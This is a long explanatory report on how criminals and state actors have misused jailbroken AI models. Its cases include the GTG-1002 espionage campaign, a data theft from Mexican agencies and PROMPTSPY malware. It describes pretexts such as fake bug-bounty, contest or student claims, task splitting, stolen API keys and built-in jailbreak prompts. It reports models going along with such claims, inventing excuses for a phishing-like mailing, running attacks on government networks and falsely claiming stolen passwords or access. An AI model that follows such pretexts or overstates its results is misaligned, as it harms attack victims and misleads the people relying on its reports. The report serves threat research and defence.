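# How criminals and state actors have misused jailbroken AI models, and what harm resulted

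## Safeguards, jailbreaks and how misuse comes to light

Large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write text and computer code on request. Many now also work as agents, running tools and taking many steps towards a goal with little human input. These abilities are useful to programmers and office workers and, for much the same reasons, to people who break into computer networks, run romance scams or write propaganda under false names. Developers forbid such uses and enforce the ban with safeguards, meaning anything a developer uses to stop harmful use, from the model's refusals to account closures.

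The people who get past the safeguards include lone fraudsters, organised criminal groups, spyware sellers and state intelligence services. Investigators call any person or group they track for malicious activity a threat actor. Most of what the public knows about threat actors' use of AI comes from reports that the developers and a few security firms have published since February 2024. How far to trust those reports depends on how the safeguards work and how people find out that one has failed.

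### What stands between a request and an answer

Commercial models require an account, and developers' first checks are on the account holder. Developers offer access only in some countries, and they look for signs that a customer is elsewhere or is reselling access. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, says that the company blocks access from Iran and can require proof of identity from accounts that seem to operate from unsupported countries, such as China or Russia, or to resell Claude without permission. Users who fail the identity check lose their accounts. These checks don't consider what the user wants to ask, so they exclude law-abiding people in Iran and don't stop a fraudster in a supported country who has a valid credit card.

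The next safeguard is the model's own training to decline harmful requests. The same network produces both refusals and useful work, so whether it refuses depends on how it interprets the conversation. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes an early example, in which a Chinese state-affiliated group that the company calls Salmon Typhoon asked for code with a potentially malicious purpose and the model declined. Refusals are inconsistent, though. In one of three linked Chinese surveillance cases that Anthropic investigated, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied across many sessions without any intervention.

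Classifiers are separate programs that score text for signs of a particular harm, and they can stop an exchange even if the main model would have continued it. An input classifier scores the user's request, sometimes before the model starts writing. An output classifier scores the answer, which helps when an innocent-looking question gets a dangerous answer. Developers tune classifiers to the subject and to the model. Anthropic recently added some for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and its biology classifiers are stricter on its more capable models. A researcher planning avian influenza experiments from an unsupported region could therefore get help only from models in the company's weakest class, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

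The same biology classifiers did little to block two projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were working on novel compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The text of a request seldom shows which of these its author intends to make.

The last layer of safeguards is review after the event. Automated systems and human investigators go back over an account's activity, compare sessions that looked harmless individually, and examine payment and network data as well as the conversations. If they find misuse, they close the accounts, but the person behind them can open another. Some services offer "zero data retention", under which no one stores the conversations, so investigators cannot review them later. A platform that covertly gave virologists in unsupported countries access to AI models used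 such a service to hide what they asked.

### Jailbreaks and other ways round

A jailbreak, in the narrow sense, is user input that by itself gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to block. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a simple case in which a group that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor, and used that role to look for flaws in the software of routers and other devices.

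Circumvention is a broader category than jailbreaking and covers any way of getting past a safeguard, including theft. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which let a program use a model and charge the use to the key's owner. The keys got the attacker past the account checks and mixed the attack traffic with that of the rightful owners. They did not affect which requests the model would refuse, so someone with a stolen key may still need a jailbreak for those requests.

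Users can also get around a model's safeguards by switching to another model. The developers of the virologists' platform built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Claude's safeguards held, but the users turned to a company with different restrictions for answers, without having to jailbreak Claude.

Real operations combine these methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined an Android backdoor, a program that gives an attacker lasting control of a phone. The backdoor sent Gemini a built-in jailbreak prompt with a harmless persona meant to get past the safety filters. Its operators could also replace blocked Gemini keys remotely to avoid losing access.

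Much misuse doesn't involve bypassing safeguards. The five state-affiliated groups in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) mostly wanted translations, public information, help with coding errors and basic scripts. Translating a technical paper, for example, doesn't require a jailbreak. This makes it hard to count jailbreaks from published cases, because a report that a spy used a chatbot doesn't establish that the spy bypassed its safeguards.

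### How developers find misuse

Some investigations begin when a safeguard blocks a request. In May 2026, a biology classifier stopped a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus and blocked every exchange connected with it. Anthropic looked further because it was concerned by the content and by the military institute named in the application. Its investigators found the covert platform behind the request, which had dozens of life-science researchers among its users.

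Other investigations begin with links between accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news. Investigators can connect such accounts through shared network addresses, hosting or work habits. Sometimes they also find links outside the developer's own service. A French advertising agency, for example, had put about 70 supposedly independent news sites on shared infrastructure, which let Anthropic trace them to a single account.

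Outside tips exposed some of the other cases. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russia's Wagner mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about one in Kenya. For the first joint disclosures, Microsoft started from infrastructure it already knew belonged to hostile groups and shared what it saw with OpenAI, which then closed the accounts. That method finds known attackers who have started using AI, but it will tend to miss people nobody was already tracking.

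Tying accounts together is easier than establishing who runs them and for whom. In a Chinese "public opinion monitoring" case, Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor and not a state body. The skill shown in a campaign is no longer much of a guide to who is behind it, because a lone operator with an AI agent can now run a campaign that once needed a team. Some users still identify themselves through carelessness. Staff of Iranian propaganda institutions hid their locations with foreign phone numbers and VPNs but named their employers and roles in conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam worker in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Stolen keys make identification harder, because the records lead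 first to the key's innocent owner.

Developers see requests in detail but often can't see what happens afterward. Anthropic writes that its visibility into an influence operation "ends once it's live", and it then relies on public reporting and other companies' data. OpenAI had the same problem with a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they targeted hundreds of people at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure, and the scammers may have exaggerated to their bosses.

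Sometimes a developer learns only by luck what happened after its model refused a request. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. If the user had edited the reports elsewhere, OpenAI might have recorded only a successful refusal.

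### What outside investigators find

People who respond to break-ins can examine the victim's systems, establish how the intruder got in and list what was taken. They often cannot tell which model the intruder used or whether it refused any requests.

How much investigators can tell depends on what the attacker leaves behind. The Android backdoor, which the security company ESET identified first, was unusually informative. Its code contained the prompt and the name of the Gemini model, so Google could work out what the AI was for. Google Threat Intelligence Group had less evidence about a script it obtained from criminals who planned a mass attack. The script exploited a previously unknown flaw to get round two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the code had textbook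 formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. They did not believe the model was Gemini and named no other. Without the conversation, nobody can say whether the criminals jailbroke a commercial model, used one that did not refuse, or ran one on their own machines. Attackers can also remove stylistic signs of AI use by tidying the code.

Servers used in attacks can also hold evidence of AI misuse. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), an account of Google's September report, describes a control server that its operators had left exposed. It held configuration and knowledge files for an AI-driven system, and later a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. Police who seize a server may get similar material, along with records that tie it to a person. Such files show what the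 operators built and stole, but they may not show whose account paid for the model or which requests the model refused before the system worked.

Of these sources, criminal forums provide the weakest evidence of results but some of the better evidence of demand. Google's September report drew on activity in cybercrime communities as well as on break-in investigations and Gemini data, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). An advertisement shows what someone hopes to sell and at what price, but not whether the product works. Leaked chat logs can be more candid because gang members are talking to one another rather than to customers. The logs can show which models the gang preferred and what it complained about, but confirming a boast still requires a victim's records.

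### What the published cases leave out

Companies choose interesting cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and presents them as the most notable and novel it has identified. Microsoft likewise called its 2024 profiles a sample, picked to represent the techniques it thought the industry should track. The share of spies, fraudsters or propagandists in a report is therefore not a reliable estimate of their share of all misuse, and a newly reported technique may be rare.

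Few figures are available on the wider activity from which the cases are drawn. One exception is Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, which found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A reader who saw only the five biology case studies would get a very different picture of how such institutions use Claude.

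Each developer also sees mainly how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work, and some of that work runs on models that no developer supervises. Combining the reports fills some gaps, but adding up the published cases would count some operations twice, because the same group appears under several names. Microsoft's Forest Blizzard, for example, overlaps with the group others call APT28 or Fancy Bear. A method of attack through hotel Wi-Fi that Microsoft described in July 2026 also appears in a Russian espionage case in Anthropic's September report.

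Published cases leave out anyone who was never caught, and this omission is the hardest to correct for. Anthropic notes that in biology, openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, while more capable ones can make every exchange look plausibly legitimate. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless users, though the extent is unknown. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, which could mean either that strong safeguards prevented it or that attackers escaped notice. Companies that sell models and security products have an interest in the first explanation. That is a reason to want outside evidence, but not to assume that attackers went unnoticed.

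Measures of harm raise a further difficulty, since they require a judgement about what the actor would have managed without AI.

### Reporting from February 2024 to November 2026

The large developers began reporting misuse publicly on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI published joint findings. Neither had yet seen particularly novel attacks, and OpenAI judged that GPT-4 offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cyber work. OpenAI reported on the use of AI for propaganda in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published on 30 May, and followed it on 9 October with *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).

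Companies published reports on misuse more often in 2025. Google issued an analysis of adversarial misuse in January, and OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) on 21 February, with further reports in June and October. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November. Google's last report of the year, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), came out on 5 November. It reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that used AI in live operations.

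Google published the February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI published its report on 25 February. Microsoft returned to the subject in March and Google in May. In September, Anthropic published a long report on activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Google published the September edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on the 8th. Help Net Security reported that Google had still not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets.

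Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google released a new edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* summarises the findings, which include a system that analysed and exploited software flaws without human involvement. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, added that attackers were still mostly targeting known, unfixed weaknesses, but much faster and on a larger scale.

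## False identities and cover stories given to the model

Many of the jailbreaks in published cases need no technical skill. The user claims a false identity or purpose that makes a harmful request look legitimate, and the model helps when it would otherwise have refused. Spies, thieves and spammers have used this method, and some malware authors have written it into their programs.

### Copied prompts that failed

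The first jailbreak attempts Google described were cruder. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) covered government-backed hackers and propagandists who used the Gemini web app, including hacking groups from more than 20 countries. The analysts found only a handful of jailbreak attempts. Users copied prompts posted online and added a line of their own at the end, such as a request for ransomware. Some reworded a refused request or sent it again, but none of these methods worked.

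One group pasted a public jailbreak prompt into Gemini and added some coding tasks. Gemini wrote a script to convert text from one encoding to another, a routine task, but refused to write the same script in a different programming language. The group also used another public jailbreak prompt to request a tool for flooding websites with traffic. Gemini refused, and the group abandoned the session.

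Copied prompts are weak because developers can read them too and train their models to resist them. These requests also asked openly for ransomware or an attack tool. Google might not have counted a jailbreak that looked like ordinary use.

### The contestant, the student and the auditor

By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported that a China-linked actor used a false identity to get around Gemini's safeguards. The actor first asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer on safety grounds. The actor then asked again while posing as a player in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which people practise hacking on machines set up for the purpose. This time Gemini gave information that could help exploit the compromised system.

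The actor then began many other requests with the same story. These requests covered phishing, attacks on particular software and email services, and web shells, which are small scripts that let an intruder run commands on a hacked server. Google's analysts thought the actor had learned from the first success. Reusing a story takes almost no effort, and a new conversation usually starts without any record of the earlier refusal. Google shut down the actor's access and used the prompts to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

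The Iranian state-sponsored group TEMP.Zagros, also called MuddyWater, used the model to research custom malware. When the model refused requests, the group's operators claimed to be students finishing a university project, or to be writing a paper or an "international article" on cybersecurity. Google did not report how often these stories worked. The group exposed itself by pasting in a script that contained the address of its command server and an encryption key, both of which Google used to disrupt the campaign.

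Other groups assigned the model a role and also invented one for themselves. UNC2814, the group behind the security-auditor role, also claimed to be auditing a device whose files it had extracted. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, it wanted flaws that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that an operator from the Chinese group APT31 similarly posed as a security researcher testing a new tool and had Gemini analyse ways into specific targets in the United States.

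It's hard to say how much the roles achieved. Ordinary users also tell models to answer as experts, hoping for better answers. Google classed UNC2814's prompts as jailbreaking but described no earlier refusal, so Gemini might have answered the same questions without the role. A role can also be close to the truth, as in one of the surveillance cases that Anthropic investigated, where the operator told Claude to act as a public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government.

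### Why an unverified claim is often enough

Hired security testers and criminal hackers do much of the same work. Both scan a system for weak points, write code to exploit them and see how far they can get. The testers have the owner's permission, but in an ordinary chat the only evidence of that permission is the user's own claim. Google acknowledged that the contest questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

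Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* is a rare account of such conversations that doesn't come from an AI company. Talos, the threat research arm of the network company Cisco, collected prompt logs that AI applications had left on users' machines. Many users only had to claim that they owned the equipment to get the model's help. Others said they were taking part in a contest or a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. Talos saw the same pattern across different models.

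Some of the bounty hunters were probably telling the truth. One had listed which systems a real programme allowed people to test and which it excluded, and had produced more than 40 findings with supporting evidence. In other cases, even with the logs, Talos could not tell whether the operator had a client or had invented one to get the model to comply. Even a true claim does not show that the operator is harmless. Anthropic found that one attacker linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group boasted of collecting legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had also infiltrated and extorted.

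One of the Talos cases shows how easily a refusal can be reversed. A man running a bulk-mail operation wanted to send "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with his site and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He replied that about 50 million people had once been members. The model accepted this and declared the subject lines accurate. The names on the data files pointed to other companies' customers, but the model came up with its own excuse for them, saying they were probably internal labels.

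A pretext also only has to work until the model has produced what the user wants. Another user in the Talos logs asked for a tool to generate heavy traffic, supposedly to test the defences of a home network, and the model built it. As the user asked for changes, it emerged that nearly 2,000 Android televisions were connecting to the system, and the model began to object. It kept objecting after the user insisted that they were his own virtual machines, but he already had the basic tool.

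Cisco Talos concluded that safeguards had offered little protection. Its logs support the narrower conclusion that simple claims often work, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Talos saw only the people whose files it recovered, and anyone who gave up after a first refusal would have left little to find.

Sometimes the user gives the model a false purpose but no false identity. In a campaign that Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw in December 2025, criminals had ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots write instructions for everyday computer problems such as freeing disk space. The criminals supplied the command presented as the solution, which installed malware. They published the conversations through the chatbots' sharing feature and bought advertisements to attract readers. Mac users who followed the instructions installed a program that steals browser data, files and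 cryptocurrency wallets.

Pretexts have worked in other fields too. A China-based user posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector and had Claude draft documents for an anti-torpedo weapon. Anthropic believes the user was actually associated with a Chinese manufacturer. The developers of the virologists' covert platform described its fallback to other models as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

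Anthropic wants to reserve its most powerful biological capabilities for users it has vetted, because the text of a biology request rarely reveals the user's intent. Vetting would give Anthropic better evidence than the user's own claims, but honest researchers who can't or won't go through it would not have access to those capabilities.

### Malware with a built-in prompt

A person can try another cover story when a model refuses a request, but malware that queries a model while running has to rely on the prompts its developers wrote in advance.

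The most developed example is PROMPTSPY, the Android backdoor whose operators could replace blocked Gemini keys. Early public reports described a single use of Gemini, keeping the malware running by pinning it in the phone's list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined the code and found a more general system for operating a phone.

PROMPTSPY uses Android's accessibility features to describe what is on the screen, and sends the description to Gemini with a fixed prompt. The prompt gives Gemini a harmless persona and presents the task as a geometry problem of locating the buttons and choosing the one that serves the stated goal. It also has rules meant to stop Gemini from making up answers. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, with coordinates, and the malware carries it out on the phone.

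A separate part of the program supplies the goal, so the operators could use one cover story for many tasks. A list of buttons doesn't show that the phone belongs to a victim, and an app that helps a disabled person use a phone might send a very similar request.

The rest of PROMPTSPY helps its operators keep control of the phone. It can record the owner's PIN or lock pattern and replay it later. If the owner tries to uninstall it, the malware places an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button, so the button seems not to work. The operators can also restart the backdoor remotely when the phone has been idle. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware and found no apps containing it on Google Play.

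PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in June 2025, prompted Gemini to act as an expert in disguising code and to rewrite the malware so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. The role did little to disguise the request, which was openly for ways to evade antivirus software. Its developers had switched off the self-rewriting function in the samples Google examined, and the malware could not yet compromise a device.

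HONESTCUE, which appeared that September, used no persona. It prompted Gemini to write a short program that would download a file and run it, as many ordinary installers do. It then ran Gemini's code in the computer's memory to fetch a second piece of malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the prompt was not malicious in itself and was unlikely to be considered malicious without the context. The deception consisted entirely of leaving that context out. Google suspected that one person or a small group was still testing the idea.

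### The theft of Mexican government data

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 targets. Three months later Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, described a campaign against Mexican government agencies. Gambit did not believe any foreign government was behind the campaign. While looking for traces that hackers leave online, it had found publicly exposed material, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes the conversations.

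The attacker wrote in Spanish, told Claude to act as an elite hacker, and claimed the work was for a bug bounty. The first task was to run a penetration test (an authorised attack meant to expose flaws) on the federal tax authority. Claude could not check the bounty claim, but it warned early on that the requests suggested malicious intent. It objected again when the attacker added rules about deleting logs and command history, which did not fit the story. "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions," it wrote, and pointed out that real testers have to document what they do.

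The attacker then stopped debating and gave Claude a detailed playbook for the operation, which Gambit says got past the safeguards. SC Media describes the change as a switch to the perspective of authorised security research. Neither account explains why Claude accepted the new approach after questioning the old one. It may have had fewer occasions to question permission because permission was already assumed in the finished plan. Similarly, a Russian-speaking fraudster in the Cisco Talos logs saved a note in the model's long-term memory that all targets were "pre-approved", so every later session began with that claim.

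Anthropic's representative told reporters that the attacker kept probing until Claude complied, and that Claude still refused some requests after the campaign began. Claude nevertheless ran thousands of commands on government networks.

Gambit said that when Claude got stuck, the attacker asked ChatGPT for advice on moving between machines, which credentials would open which systems, and the risk of detection. OpenAI said its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules. Both statements could be true if the useful answers came from questions that looked innocent, but the public accounts don't establish whether they did.

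Gambit first reported that 150 gigabytes of data had been stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, voter records, civil registry files and government employees' credentials. The attacker had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Gambit published a technical report in April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* gives Gambit's revised account, in which a small group breached nine agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and also took 15.5 million vehicle records with names, addresses and number plates. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so the taxpayer figure cannot be a count of living people.

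Mexican officials dispute parts of this. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied any breach of its systems. The tax authority also dismissed the report, according to SC Media. Gambit, which had a commercial interest in publicity, published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

The evidence for the jailbreak is stronger than the evidence for the size of the theft. Anthropic investigated, confirmed that the attacker had jailbroken Claude, and banned the accounts, but that does not establish how much data the attacker took from the agencies. When Gambit first published, it did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with the stolen identities.

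Anthropic also said that it gives Claude examples of malicious use to learn from, and that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that can disrupt misuse.

### Requests that stayed refused

In several of the conversations that Cisco Talos recovered, the model would not test a company's systems until the user supplied a link to a bug bounty programme or a written agreement as proof of permission. In another, it agreed to confirm flaws by reading data but not to change anything on a live system, even for a bounty. Some users got past such limits by repeating that the work was for a bounty. Talos gives the example of a request to plant a backdoor.

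UNC795, a Chinese group, used Gemini several days a week throughout its operations. Gemini did not comply with the group's attempts to create capabilities that broke Google's policies, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, but the group still used the model to fix code and do research.

Pretexts are weakest when the request is visibly harmful. Permission from a system's owner can turn a break-in into a legitimate test, but no job title makes it acceptable to set up named people for arrest or worse. In the Central African propaganda operation, a Russian-speaking user wanted Claude to name real people as militants to draw the security forces' attention to them. Anthropic reports that Claude refused, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

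The same user had more success by rewording his requests. He had Claude score radio staff on their articles, partly by their politics, to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting, he relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

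## Splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks

In task splitting, the user divides a harmful project into parts that each have an ordinary use, asks the model for them separately and combines the results elsewhere. Because no single request looks suspicious, the user doesn't need a pretext and can succeed without lying to the model.

### How the parts hide the whole

Suppose a woman wants to throw a surprise party for a colleague but doesn't trust anyone in the office to keep it secret. She asks one person which evening he is free, another what cake he likes, and a third for an old photograph of him. Each answers an ordinary question and has no reason to suspect a party. Anyone who saw all three questions together would probably guess. Examining each question more closely would not help, because people ask such things for many reasons.

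Similarly, a model will probably refuse to write a whole program that steals passwords. But much of what the program needs also appears in legitimate software, such as a sign-in window or code that sends a file to a chat account. The user can request these parts on different days and assemble them on a private computer, where no AI developer is monitoring the work.

Refusals and classifiers depend on the text available to them. In one long conversation, that text includes the earlier requests, and the model may detect their purpose, as it did with the Cisco Talos user whose traffic tool turned out to control nearly 2,000 televisions. A new conversation removes that history, and a new account also separates the records that investigators would need to compare. Even if investigators connect the requests later, the user already has the code. Stricter refusals would mostly hurt ordinary programmers,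 who send the same requests.

Splitting a project by hand takes skill, since the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Agents can take over much of this work. A lead agent, or the software around it, breaks a job into steps and passes each one to a sub-agent, a separate instance of the model with its own instructions. Stored files keep the plan and results between sessions, so the user doesn't have to explain the project again. Dividing the work this way can hide the user's intent from a sub-agent that never receives the plan and so cannot object to it. But if the software loads the plan into every session, the model and the classifiers can read it.

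### Malware built in pieces

The clearest evidence that splitting helps comes from an Iranian threat actor that Anthropic tracks as GTG-30006. The actor used free Claude accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the actor broke projects into what looked like ordinary web-development jobs and had Claude carry them out in later, smaller sessions.

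In these sessions, the actor obtained fake Microsoft and antivirus login windows that captured passwords, and web pages that posed as anti-censorship tools and attacked only visitors from Iran. Claude also helped build Windows spyware that took screenshots and recorded what people typed while Telegram was open. Other scripts could copy whole Outlook mailboxes. Anthropic found that the actor used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run live operations. It gave no count of victims.

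The case shows that splitting the project into smaller requests weakened the safeguards, but the size of the effect is unclear because Anthropic did not publish a refusal rate for those requests or say how many direct requests it had counted.

OpenAI had described the same behaviour in October 2025. A Russian-speaking operator with several ChatGPT accounts wanted tools for controlling other people's computers and stealing their passwords. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, including a program to record keystrokes. The operator instead asked for what OpenAI calls "building-block code", such as routines for reading browser data, watching the clipboard or uploading files through a Telegram bot, and probably assembled the malware elsewhere. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel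 for those groups.

The operator already had technical skill. Many of the prompts required detailed knowledge of Windows, and the operator kept refining the same code from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the operator abilities unavailable from public sources. The company could not say whether the finished tools worked or whom they harmed.

In the same report, OpenAI described a group of Korean-language accounts that also sought help with malware. Each account kept to one kind of task, such as setting up private network connections or converting browser extensions. This would have made each account's history look unremarkable, although OpenAI did not say the users intended this. The activity overlapped with a known campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea. OpenAI noted similarities to North Korean groups but could not confirm who was responsible.

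OpenAI says many of these requests fall in a "gray zone" between innocent use and abuse, so it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour rather than relying on isolated exchanges.

Even when users don't deliberately split a project, a request to build software can reveal less about its purpose than a request to use it. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two linked Iranian surveillance units, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance tools. One of the resulting tools was a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times utility but collected the identities of social media users. A weapons-engineering cell in northern Yemen deliberately split its work so that no single session revealed its full purpose.

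### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a much larger operation that combined task splitting with a cover story. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that as many as four succeeded and that some of these yielded sensitive information. Anthropic told the newspaper that the hackers had not broken into any part of the US government.

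The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to open-source security tools. After a person entered a target, the framework divided the attack into jobs, such as scanning for weak points or testing a password, and gave them to Claude sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the sub-agents did not have the context of the wider attack.

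The operators still needed a pretext, so they claimed to work for legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic says instead that the operators told Claude it was itself an employee of such a firm. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of hackers' methods, lists both the personas and the splitting of tasks among the ways the operators got past the safeguards.

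The two methods probably reinforced each other. The cover story made the work look like an authorized security test, and splitting the work hid much of the evidence against that story from each sub-agent. Anthropic did not report how often Claude refused, so we cannot tell whether either method would have worked alone.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours mapping a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting account details from a database, creating a hidden account for later access and sorting the data by intelligence value, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. In each example, people accounted for at most a seventh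 of the working time.

The operators still made the main decisions. They chose the targets, and they decided when to move from scouting to attack and whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a network. Anthropic says they made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

Claude recorded its progress in text files listing the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the data it had extracted. The operators could use these files to resume an attack after an interruption or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic saw signs that they later passed their access to other teams.

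Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified about the campaign in December 2025. He preliminarily estimated that one operator used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes said it had got into an internal system when it had not. The operators had to verify every claimed result, which Graham said made the campaign less effective.

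Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, after one of its automated systems prompted a human investigation. Although the individual tasks looked innocent, the sustained volume of activity was suspicious. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic closed accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

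### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Their most concrete complaint was that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to search their own systems for an intruder. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who said that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who complained that Anthropic had not identified the hackers' tools or explained how an organisation would recognise an AI agent in its network.

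Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other leading AI developers. The public still could not check the account, and outsiders could not ask the victims about it because Anthropic did not name them.

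Other investigators have published more. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity released indicators of compromise with its report on UTA0388, a group with suspected links to China that it believed was using language models. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with the group's. Readers could compare Volexity's account of the attacks with OpenAI's account of the conversations, but for GTG-1002 they had only the AI developer's account.

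Critics also questioned how autonomous the campaign had been. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic's own diagram showed at least four steps where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. Klein agreed that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and said that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human labour. The 80 to 90 percent figure appears to cover only the running of the attacks, not the engineering behind them.

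Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wanted far more detail, including which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic's examples and its count of human decisions partly answer the question about human involvement. Nobody outside the company can check the estimates without prompts, logs or a record of failures. Anthropic originally wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this error the day after publication.

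The hacking techniques were less disputed. Graham accepted that the campaign had applied known methods at scale and produced no fundamentally new ones. Anthropic bases its claim that the campaign was novel on how much of the work Claude did, which outsiders cannot measure.

Some researchers wondered why Chinese state hackers would use Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group could have used a private model with less risk of exposure, and hypothesized that it had wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That fits poorly with Graham's testimony that the group had invested significant resources in avoiding detection. Perhaps the hackers found that Claude Code worked better than their alternatives, but the public evidence doesn't show why they chose it.

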